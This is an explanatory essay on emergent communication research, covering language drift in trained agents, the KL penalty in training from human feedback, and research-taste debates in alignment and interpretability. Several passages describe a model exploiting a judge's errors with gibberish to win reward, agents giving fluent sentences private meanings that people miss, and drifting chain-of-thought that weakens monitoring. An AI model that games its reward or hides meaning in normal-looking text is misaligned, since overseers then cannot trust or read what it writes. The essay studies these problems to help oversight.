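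The comparison of wording is less conclusive for the agents. With turns of 59 words, almost any two descriptions of a shape will overlap, so the measure could hardly have detected a pact. The lack of shortening in the descriptions is stronger evidence. But the agents faced no penalty for long messages, and because their sessions were shorter, they described each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaduguru and colleagues in which models did form short conventions after training that rewarded success and penalised length. Chaabouni and colleagues' from-scratch agents had responded to a length penalty in the same way.

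Agents can also shorten their messages when instructed to. Carmeli and colleagues had GPT-4o agents identify one of ten flags from descriptions of about ten characters. Agents using ordinary language were right 79 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the sender to invent a concise language and share it with the receiver, accuracy rose to 89 per cent. Invented languages also improved accuracy with photographs, but not consistently with computer-generated scenes of simple objects.

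*GlossoGen*, whose authors include Simon Kirby, tested what makes such codes develop in a more complicated task. Only one agent could see and treat the patient, and only the other knew the treatments. Both had to send and receive information, and they chose when to do so. In early tests the patient was human, and the models relied on medical knowledge from their training, so the researchers made the patient a cube-shaped alien with invented symptoms.

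The experiment used three commercial models and varied how many characters the agents could send and whether they could discuss their performance between rounds. Each combination had 10 runs, for a total of 120. With 2,000 characters per round, the agents kept to English and succeeded 92 per cent of the time. With 150 characters, they mostly failed without discussion. With it, they often developed compact codes very different from English, but still failed more often than not.

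Two weaker open models never developed such codes. In further tests, one of them partly learned existing codes by watching other agents use them. Newcomers also asked what particular terms meant, although the researchers had not designed the task for this. They asked less often about terms they could work out from their parts. Receivers in single-turn referential games could not ask such questions.

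### What the models bring with them

A language model has already learned what "red", "circle" and "two" mean before these games begin. In most of the studies it receives the objects as English words, so it has to invent labels but not categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, trained from scratch, had to form their own categories, and they grouped unrelated things together. A language model is unlikely to do this, but experiments with one cannot show how agents come to form sensible categories.

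Prompts can also provide part of the solution. Talebirad and colleagues told the sender to develop consistent conventions and give different objects different codes. Agents trained from scratch have to learn from rewards that this helps.

The biggest open question is why the models' languages become regular. Kouwenhoven and colleagues treat language models as relatively unbiased learners, and cite experiments in which GPT-2 models struggled with artificial languages whose word order was unnatural. Some of the preference for structure may therefore come from the network's design. But a model trained on human text has also seen thousands of examples of words built from reusable parts, and could be applying what it learned. Repeating the experiment with a trained language model cannot separate the two causes. Researchers would have to train similar networks without human language and compare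 them, which would be an emergent communication experiment with larger agents than the field has used.

Human participants in laboratory studies of language evolution have the same limitation, since they already speak a language. Such studies can still show how conventions spread, get shorter or become easier to learn. Language models allow researchers to run them faster and with more control, for example through the invented setting in *GlossoGen* and the artificial pairs in Wang and colleagues' study. Agents that start without a language remain the better test of how language originates.

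## Language drift and the reading of unfamiliar codes

Agents trained from scratch start without a language, so the codes they develop are unfamiliar from the beginning. When a model that already writes English is trained for reward, its writing can become less readable to people, which is called language drift. Early researchers treated drift mainly as an obstacle to building agents that talk with people. It now also matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they often depend on reading what the systems write.

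### Facebook's negotiation agents

In the best-known case, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they reported different deals. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One then practised against another, with its own score as the reward.

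When both agents learned during practice, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed as a model that only imitated people. After every four updates for reward, they also trained the other agent once on human dialogues. The published results come from this setup.

The fixed partner kept the language readable, but the agent mostly learned to beat that partner. It outscored the model that had only imitated people by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. It lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0, and reached a deal with them in 67 per cent of negotiations, compared with 77 per cent for the imitation model.

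The odd language that made the news came from the discarded experiments. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces an exchange that The Atlantic had printed. One agent kept repeating "balls have zero to me", followed by a long string of further "to me"s, and the other answered with variations on "i can i i everything else". A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. A transcript cannot show whether the repetitions carried information or whether the agents ignored them and reached deals out of habit, as the agents in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games did.

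Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. He was illustrating how repetition could work, not translating the exchange. He also pointed out that nobody is bilingual in AI and human languages, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*.

That headline was typical of the coverage in the summer of 2017. Some stories described alarmed researchers hurriedly abandoning the project, but Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. The press was right that the bots' language had changed and that Facebook had stopped the runs in which they didn't use English normally, but the team stopped them because it wanted bots that could talk with people. It then rewarded the bots for using English correctly. Lewis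 called the drift neither important nor particularly surprising.

The linguist who wrote the Language Log post doubted that the bots' communication system would have any direct descendants in ten years. That was reasonable for one accidental code, but the drift that produced it kept recurring. In December 2017, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* reported drift in agents that identified objects in pictures through dialogue. Changing the reward made the dialogue easier to interpret, but drift remained the method's main problem.

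### Why nothing holds English in place

In a cooperative game, the reward depends on what the receiver does, and not on how the sender words the message. Suppose a sender $s$ describes an object $x$ and a receiver $r$ acts on the message. Now swap the meanings of the words according to some rule $\sigma$, and let the receiver undo the swap. The reward is the same:

$$R\big(x,\ r(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(x))))\big)=R\big(x,\ r(s(x))\big)$$

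Two agents that both say "punk" for "child" can do as well at their task as two that say "child", so ordinary usage is just one of an enormous number of equivalent codes.

Equal rewards mean that nothing pulls the agents back to English, but other factors move them away from it. One is random variation in training. Another is that some wordings are easier for the networks to learn or tell apart. Common words such as "the" do little to distinguish one message from another, so training a sender only for reward does little to preserve them. It also does little to shorten messages when extra words carry no penalty, which may explain some of the repetition.

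Drift takes several forms. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes changes in grammar, such as "is it a cat?" becoming "is cat?", from changes in meaning. In a third form, the language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another.

Drift is not always a fault. Human languages also change as speakers adapt to each other, and Brandizzi notes that linguists have studied this since the early twentieth century. But people keep up with a changing language by using it, and an overseer outside the agents' training doesn't have that opportunity.

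### Measuring drift through translation

To measure drift, researchers need to know what a message should have said. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used a translation game in which one agent translated a French sentence into English and a second translated that English into German. Both agents first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks, then trained together on captions of 30,000 pictures. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could drift. Because the captions also existed in English, the researchers could measure the drift by comparing the first agent's English with them.

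They tried two constraints. The first used a language model to reward the sender for plausible English. The second, visual grounding, used a model that matches captions to pictures, and rewarded the sender when its English fitted the picture. With both, the reward for a message $m$ is

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{picture}\mid m)$$

where $p_B$ is the second agent's probability for the correct German sentence, $p_{LM}$ is the language model's probability for the message, and $p_G$ measures how well the message fits the picture. The two $\beta$s set the strength of the constraints.

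The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The language model in these runs was trained on Wikipedia.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
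| Reward and both constraints | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training for reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. The researchers had limited the length of the English messages, so excess length alone does not explain the low English score. In one message, "an old man wearing a black jacket" became "a old teaching black", and the word "table" later appeared six times in a row. The second agent still produced the German for "man". One model also used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the English reference had "child". Nothing in its training data connected the two words, so the agents must have developed this meaning together.

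Most of the recovery in English came from the language model. With one trained on picture captions, the English score rose to 26.24, almost its original level. But a fluent sentence can still be wrong, and this constraint also encouraged habits unrelated to the captions, such as adding quotation marks. Grounding helped keep the meaning, and the researchers found no cases like "punk" when they used both constraints.

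The constraints also improved the German, so the agents did not need to drift from English to do the task well here. Staying close to English seems to have helped them find a better solution. However, the method relies on pictures, which can fix the meanings of words such as "child" and "jacket", but many things people need to discuss with a machine do not appear in a picture.

### Learning from a drifting teacher

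Lu and colleagues wanted a remedy that needed neither pictures nor a separate language model. They adapted iterated learning to preserve a language instead of creating one. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with agents that already know some English and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agents, called students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for reward, for a limited time.
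3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many examples, and train the student sender to imitate them, again for a limited time.
4. Train the student receiver to understand the new student sender.

In seeded iterated learning, the student should pick up what is regular in the teacher's messages before it has time to memorise the oddities. In the same French–English–German game, but with a different training method, reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

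Two further tests support the explanation. After most rounds of imitation, a language model scored the student's English as more plausible than its teacher's. The method also held back the drift only while it was running. When the researchers switched to ordinary reward training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score fell sharply each time while the German kept improving.

Lu and colleagues' method filters out irregular language better than it detects a wrong meaning. A consistent change, such as "punk" for "child", may still get through because a student can easily copy a regular substitution. They also still saw drift with rare words.

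The main alternative was to keep training on human examples alongside the game, as Facebook had done. Researchers then have to choose how much weight to give them. With a low weight, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. With a weight 50 times as high, the English was 1.2 points better than under seeded iterated learning, but the German was 3.6 points worse. Later that year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that training with human data mixed in could collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning made agents worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

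### Fluent sentences with private meanings

Scores for English do not measure whether people would understand a message as the agents do. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested this in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020). A speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick it out, so guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers trained several speakers with agent listeners, then replaced those listeners with people and collected 400 answers for each speaker.

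| Speaker | Success with its agent listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, not trained for reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on reward and captions together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model, reward trains only the choice of caption | 83% | 86% |

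The speaker that did best with its agent listener was useless to people. Three of the other speakers improved with their agent listeners but became harder for people to understand than the captioning model they started from. The penalty recovered only some of the loss.

The speaker in the last row did better because training on reward could not change its English. Its captioning model stayed fixed and produced 20 possible descriptions, and a second part of the speaker learned to choose among them. This part preferred captions that were likely for the picture and that it estimated would lead a listener to the right scene. The method works only if one of the 20 captions is useful. Lazaridou and colleagues expected trouble with a general language model such as GPT-2, because its suggestions might not fit the situation at all.

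Even a speaker that could choose only among captions written by people developed private meanings. At first, people understood the speaker 92 per cent of the time, and its agent listener understood it 88 per cent of the time. After the researchers let both agents adjust how they processed images, the agent listener's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the agent listener picked the correct scene. The two agents may have come to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or to signal the brightness of the image.

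Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It is the most serious kind of drift for oversight, because the text is grammatical and literally true, and a reader has no reason to suspect that it means anything more. They found it by comparing how often human and agent listeners succeeded, which requires a task with a known right answer. The gap was modest, at eight percentage points.

### The divergence penalty and training from human feedback

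The penalty in the table is the remedy most familiar from later work on language models. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[R(x,m)\big]-\beta\sum_m \pi(m\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_0(m\mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two models give every message the same probability and grows as they move apart. If the reward for each message stays fixed, the best possible model is

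$$\pi^*(m\mid x)\propto \pi_0(m\mid x)\,e^{R(x,m)/\beta}$$

This shows how the penalty limits drift from English. Suppose the original model writes "child" 2,000 times as often as "punk". If the two words get the same reward, the trained model keeps that ratio. For "punk" to become as likely as "child", its reward would have to be higher by $\beta\ln 2000$, or about $7.6\beta$.

The guarantee is weaker when the listener is learning too, because the reward for a word then changes during training. The penalty also applies only to wording, so it is almost zero when a speaker uses a likely caption, such as "Mike has a hat", with a private meaning.

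Emergent communication researchers used this penalty early but did not invent it. Both Lazaridou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues credit Havrylov and Titov, who in 2017 pushed their agents' messages towards the statistics of English captions. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) had already used the same kind of objective to improve a trained model's output while preserving what the model had learned from data. It took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller seeks reward while staying close to its usual behaviour.

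*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an influential early paper on training language models from human feedback, also used the penalty. It credits the idea to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who wrote *Sequence Tutor*, so the penalty came to this work mainly from outside emergent communication. But the two fields were close. Jaques also introduced the speaker consistency measure for communicating agents, and Lazaridou and colleagues cited the human-preferences paper in 2020 when they suggested that their speakers could learn from human rewards.

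In the human-preferences paper, a model was also trained without the penalty to continue stories in ways that an automatic judge would score as positive. It produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the judge scored very highly, and an extra reward for varied output did not prevent this. The model had found text that exploited the judge's mistakes. The two could not have developed a private code, because the judge was fixed. The penalty here therefore has to outweigh the extra reward for bad text, whereas in the translation game it has to break ties between equally good wordings.

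Work on drift did later contribute directly to training from human feedback. In 2023 Michael Noukhovitch, an organiser of the 2020 workshop, and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, which keeps a running average of the model's weights during training. At intervals it resets the model to this average, then resets the average to the original model. The average lags behind the latest model, so it has drifted less but keeps some of what the model has learned.

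Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the method on a small translation game like Lee and colleagues', on a larger sentiment task, and on a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The method gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of training steps. They treated language drift, reward hacking and the "alignment tax" as names for one phenomenon, in which reward rises while performance in other areas falls.

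### Translating a code nobody speaks

Preventing drift does not help researchers read a code that is already unfamiliar. Lazaridou and Baroni compare this task to linguistic fieldwork with an alien race. Researchers do not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, whether a symbol means the same thing in every context, or whether a message is a statement or a request.

Ordinary machine translation learns from sentences paired with their translations, but no such pairs exist for agents' messages. In "Translating Neuralese" (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed instead to treat an agent's message and a human phrase as having the same meaning if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

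Take a game with three possible objects. From records of when an agent sends message 7, a listener can calculate how likely each object is after receiving it. Records of people playing the same game give the same information for English phrases. These invented figures show the calculation:

| Message | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message 7 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
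| "The red one" | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| "The circle" | 48% | 4% | 48% |

The method chooses the phrase $h$ whose beliefs are closest to those of the agent's message $z$, averaged over the listener's situations $c$:

$$\operatorname{translation}(z)=\arg\min_h\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x\mid h,c)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence is about 0.03 for "the red one" and 1.09 for "the circle", so message 7 translates as "the red one". Picking whatever people say most often in the situations where the agent sends message 7 would be simpler, but it could select a common, vague phrase such as "that one", which gives the listener no information.

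The method requires data from people playing the same game, with enough examples to estimate when they use each phrase, and a list of the facts a message might be about. It works poorly if the agents make distinctions that people have no words for. For example, Bouchacourt and Baroni's sender represented a cabin and a telephone as almost identical, so it might use one message for both. The method would still return the nearest English phrase, so a reader also needs to know how much the phrase and the message diverge in meaning.

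A translation can also fail in new situations. If all the red objects in the records are large, "red" and "large" lead to the same beliefs, and the records don't show which one the agent means. Researchers would have to test the agent on small red objects to find out.

### Unfamiliar language in written reasoning

A chain of thought can drift for much the same reason as a message. Many developers now train models on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct final answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on the reasoning before the answer. A model can therefore write its reasoning in any way that leads it to the right answer. The same network writes and reads the reasoning, so any change in how it writes can come with a matching change in how it reads.

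The clearest case of mixed languages came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at solving problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the model's reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered its performance.

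The drop might mean that switching languages helped the model reason, or only that training toward a second goal weakened training toward the first. Mixing languages also has an innocent explanation. The underlying model had learned from large amounts of both Chinese and English, and if it can continue equally well in either, a reward for correct answers does not favor staying in one. A bilingual person can still read the result. DeepSeek's remedy, like Lee and colleagues' language-model constraint, rewards the form of the text, and neither can establish that the words have their usual meanings.

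Odd vocabulary is harder to interpret. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" where their ordinary meanings did not seem to fit. These could be private terms, like "punk" for "child", or verbal habits that reward training never removed because they did no harm. The extracts alone cannot show which, so researchers would have to replace the odd words with ordinary ones, or remove them, and see whether the model's answers changed.

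*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* offers some evidence for the harmless explanation, although it did not measure vocabulary. It measured how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning, by cutting the reasoning short at different points, and whether a separate reader could reach the same answer from the reasoning. On tasks where trained models scored low on both measures, training without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it. If the answer depends little on the reasoning in such tasks, the wording can drift without affecting the reward. An overseer would then have less reason to worry about strange text, but could also learn less from text that looks normal.

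*Translating Neuralese* could in principle be adapted to this problem. Researchers can cut the reasoning short at different points to see how each part changes the probability the model assigns to each answer, and a translator could look for an ordinary sentence that changes those probabilities in the same way. But two steps that make the same answer more likely can have quite different contents. Researchers also cannot list everything a page of reasoning might be about, as they can for a message in a small game.

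Models can also move away from ordinary English without any reward training. When *GlossoGen* made messages costly and let agents discuss their performance between rounds, the messages' average perplexity, which measures how poorly an English language model predicted them, rose from about 320 to 1,700. The models' weights never changed, and the agents had an obvious reason to abbreviate. Shorthand can raise perplexity, so a high score alone does not indicate training drift or an attempt to hide something.

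Researchers kept studying drift. Elastic Reset took the question directly from translation games to chatbots, and the same concern now appears in work on reward hacking and on monitoring models' reasoning. *GlossoGen* explicitly connects emergent languages with the risk that people will be unable to monitor agents. Pragmatic drift received less attention in this later work. Rewards for staying in one language and penalties for unusual wording make text look normal, but the agents that used "Mike has a hat" as a private signal would have earned the rewards and avoided the penalties.

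## Judging a research programme before its results are in

Referential games did not lead to general intelligence, but someone choosing a doctoral topic in 2019 had to decide without knowing what language models would be able to do in 2022. They could use general advice about choosing problems and the results the field had already published.

### Advice on choosing problems

In his well-known 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming urged scientists to ask what the important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel and antigravity, however valuable a solution would be. He also noticed that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea suggests how to attack one.

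A reasonable attack on a problem is hard to recognise. In 2017 emergent communication researchers thought they had one, because deep networks had recently become able to invent codes for photographs. GPT-3 later offered a new way to build machines that talk, and the researchers who left for language models after 2020 behaved much as Hamming described in his remark about dropping everything.

In the March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods which can use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of the subject. Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision.

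A reader in 2019 could have drawn opposite conclusions about emergent communication from Sutton's essay. Agents that invent a code by playing together use almost no human knowledge, and Sutton counted learning by self-play among the successes in Go. A language model, by contrast, learns from text that people wrote. But researchers knew how to spend more computing power on predicting text, and nobody had shown that agents in communication games kept gaining abilities as the games and networks grew. Researchers can use the essay here mainly as a reminder to check whether more computing power helps. It concerns methods for building capable systems, so it has little bearing on whether a small network can explain why common words are short.

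More recently, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has written about how people acquire research taste. Nanda uses the term for every judgement call in a project, from picking the problem to deciding which odd result to follow up, and thinks people learn it mostly from feedback. Judgement about problems improves much more slowly than judgement about experiments, because a researcher can find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed but may need months or years to find out that the problem was badly chosen. Nanda advises researchers to write down predictions before they see results, and to guess a mentor's answer before asking for it.

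A student who guesses a mentor's answers learns the mentor's taste, including its mistakes. A student of emergent communication in 2019 would probably have learned to value compositionality, shortly before Chaabouni and colleagues found that it hardly predicted generalisation.

### Five questions, asked at two dates

The history of emergent communication suggests five more specific questions:

1. If the experiment succeeds, which aim does it advance?
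2. Could the score rise without the thing one cares about?
3. Does the finding survive a harder task, a new partner or a larger model?
4. Is there a cheaper route to the same goal?
5. Will anyone else answer the question if this group stops?

The table's answers to these questions use only what was public in December 2019, when the field held its third workshop, and in April 2022, when it held its last. ChatGPT came out seven months after the second date. Anyone writing such questions today knows that the field declined, so the questions probably fit this field better than they would fit another.

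| Question | December 2019 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Which aim does success advance? | The study of language evolution, and protocols for machines; the link to general intelligence is unclear | The same |
| Could the score rise anyway? | Yes for success and reward; unclear for topographic similarity | Yes for all three |
| Does the finding survive changes? | Mostly untested | Sometimes; larger agents still mostly untested |
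| Is there a cheaper route? | Probably for talking with people; unclear for general intelligence | Yes for both, but not for studying how language began |
| Will others answer it? | Yes for general intelligence and chatbots; few for the rest | The same |

A researcher can answer the question about aims by saying what they would do next if an experiment succeeded. Someone studying why codes become regular could change another condition, or run the same experiment with people. The next step was much less clear for someone pursuing general intelligence. A pair of agents that wins 99 per cent of its rounds has little more to learn from the game, and a slightly harder game would not obviously bring it closer to reasoning. Researchers could have seen this in 2019 without knowing anything about language models.

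By December 2019, two published studies had also warned that scores could mislead. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had won their game even when random noise replaced the photographs, and Lowe and colleagues' agents had sent messages that looked informative but that their partners ignored. Topographic similarity was harder to judge. Anyone could have worked out on paper that a synonym lowers it, but an early study of iterated learning had linked it to success on unseen objects, and the strongest contrary evidence appeared only in 2020. Researchers could not yet have known whether topographic similarity predicted that success, but they could have tested it with small agents and a set of objects kept out of training.

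By 2019, hardly anyone had checked whether findings held when the task or partner changed. A missing test is less worrying than a failed one, but it is a reason to run the test before building on the result. By April 2022, Chaabouni and colleagues had run larger experiments, which reproduced the finding that more candidates led to better codes, but not the finding that replacing listeners made codes easier to learn.

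Hindsight matters most when judging the alternative of learning from human text. Facebook's negotiating agents had started from human dialogues in 2017, so this already looked like the easier way to build machines that talk with people. But GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs that often contradicted themselves, and it was reasonable to doubt that more text would teach such a model to reason. GPT-3 weakened that doubt in 2020, and by early 2022 OpenAI had trained a version of it to follow instructions.

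Foerster told the TalkRL podcast that they aimed in their research to find and fill blind spots in the field. When Foerster began a doctorate, deep reinforcement learning was becoming popular, but few people had realised that training several agents together was an important problem. General intelligence was not a blind spot by 2019, because large companies would pursue it whatever emergent communication researchers did. Far fewer people were studying how messages acquire meaning or why agents' English drifts. However, people may also neglect a question because it is unimportant or hopeless, so neglect counts in a topic's favour only if an answer would advance some aim.

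Someone who asked these questions in December 2019 would have had good reason to stop presenting referential games as a route to general intelligence, and to add tests with noise and altered messages to new experiments. They would have had no good basis for predicting how soon language models would hold useful conversations.

### Easy problems and important ones

Referential games were popular partly because they produced results quickly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) makes a similar criticism of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He compares most of its researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

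Wentworth's main explanation is selection, illustrated with two invented newcomers. Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with its sensors. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders support him. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people working on whatever yields results, regardless of its importance. Wentworth adds that many people reach the hard part of a problem, see no way in, and turn to an easier version before they have thought of a reason to. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and giving them a community of their own.

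The selection story fits emergent communication quite well, since far more studies used referential games than question-and-answer games. But the story alone cannot show that the popular problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledges this, assumes that most alignment work misses the important problems, and refers readers to earlier essays for the argument.

One reviewer on the forum LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. If one problem is ten times as important as another but offers a hundredth of the chance of progress, the easier problem is the better choice. Hamming would have agreed, since he did not count a problem as important unless there was a way to attack it. The reviewer also thought that most of the essay reflected a difference in taste, because Wentworth likes approaches modelled on physics and most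 alignment researchers do not. A more sympathetic reviewer still doubted that researchers have to aim directly at the central problem, and thought that people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

The dispute is largely about whether progress on the easy problem carries over to the hard one. In emergent communication it sometimes did not, as the larger experiment with new listeners showed. Defenders of tractable work therefore need some evidence that their results carry over, and Wentworth would need evidence for the opposite claim.

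### The case for unfashionable work

All five questions favour research whose value someone can already explain. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that a field also needs work that does badly by current standards. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Some of the small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. People can find new uses for ideas too, but only if someone keeps working on those ideas in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues think this is harder in machine learning because researchers judge most work on benchmarks, which are shared tests with comparable scores.

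Someone who asked in 2003 whether a simpler method would do the same job would have advised against working on the LSTM, a network with a form of memory that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Support vector machines, which were simpler, did better on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers paid the LSTM little attention for about a decade. It later powered voice assistants and helped lead to the transformer.

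Asking which aim a success would advance can also mislead. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis that was about numerical errors and did not mention neural networks. A third case is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

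Lotfi and colleagues want to use other standards alongside benchmarks. A conference could rank papers separately for novelty and benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. It could also choose partly at random among papers of similar quality, and treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of a new idea. They cite a formal model from 2007 in which scientists who share fewer results take longer to agree but are more likely to reach the right answer.

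The examples Lotfi and colleagues give all succeeded in the end, which makes their argument hard to test. A list of successes doesn't show how many neglected ideas deserved their neglect. They concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field missed, and compare the situation to conservation. Biologists cannot tell which lost species would have proved essential, but many people accept the case for protecting biodiversity anyway. This is a good reason to keep some variety in research, but a funder can't use it to decide how much variety to pay for, and a student can't use it to decide which unpopular topic to choose.

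Emergent communication never had a common benchmark, so losing to other approaches on one cannot explain its decline. It offers a small example of reuse, since Noukhovitch and colleagues drew on earlier work with translation games when they developed a way to limit drift in a chatbot. Many of its experiments run on a desktop computer, so continuing them costs little. That makes the argument for keeping a variety of research programmes stronger for such work than for a programme that needs a data centre.

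Lotfi and colleagues think the danger of agreeing on a score too early is greatest in safety research. The rules of Go settle whether a program has won, but people still dispute what it means for a system to be aligned or interpretable. Researchers who agree on a score before resolving that dispute may get better at something other than what they wanted.

### A current case: interpretability by proxy task

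Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Its most ambitious form, mechanistic interpretability, aimed to reverse-engineer them completely and grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of this project "probably dead".

Nanda's team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argued that each project should serve a goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI, and that researchers should measure progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem with a checkable result. For example, they might try to discover a hidden goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model, or predict which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team recommended trying the simplest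 methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and developing new ones only if those fail.

The approach does well on two of the questions that caused trouble for emergent communication research. Researchers have to say which aim a project serves before they start, and they have to look for an easier way to achieve it. A team that follows the rule cannot spend a year building an elaborate tool for a problem that a well-worded prompt would solve.

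Research on finding hidden goals in models is more vulnerable to misleading scores. Researchers could get better at finding goals that other researchers planted but not those that arose during ordinary training, because planted goals may leave more obvious traces. For the same reason, success on one model may not carry over to a larger one. A fairer test would use goals that a different team had planted by several methods, including some the first team had never seen, much as a test of an emergent code could use an agent that had not trained with the agents that developed it.

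*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field cannot pursue both understanding and proxy scores, because the scores end up displacing understanding as the goal. It gives the example of tools that describe a network's internal activity in English. Such a tool may do well on a task even though nobody can trace which part of the activity led to the description, and the description may be invented. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes an objection closer to the argument from exaptation. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, so requiring a plan in advance might exclude the most important work.

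Nanda's team has an answer to both objections. It uses proxy tasks to stop researchers from fooling themselves, but still allows projects that begin with curiosity if researchers limit their exploration time and then check their findings on a proxy task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the tasks as a way to work on critical safety problems using today's models. The team's approach is a reasonable reply to the charge that the scores replace understanding, as long as the exploratory projects get time and staff.

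There is also some evidence that exploration can produce measurable improvements. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network responded to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones. It also credits the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, with improving the design of another type of network.

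If many interpretability teams adopt the same approach, it becomes more important to ask who else will do the work. Complete reverse-engineering may be a poor bet for most teams but still be worth a few people's time.

### Measuring research taste

Most of these disputes are about whose judgement to trust, and researchers have begun to measure that judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models prefer the same research proposals as experienced people. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

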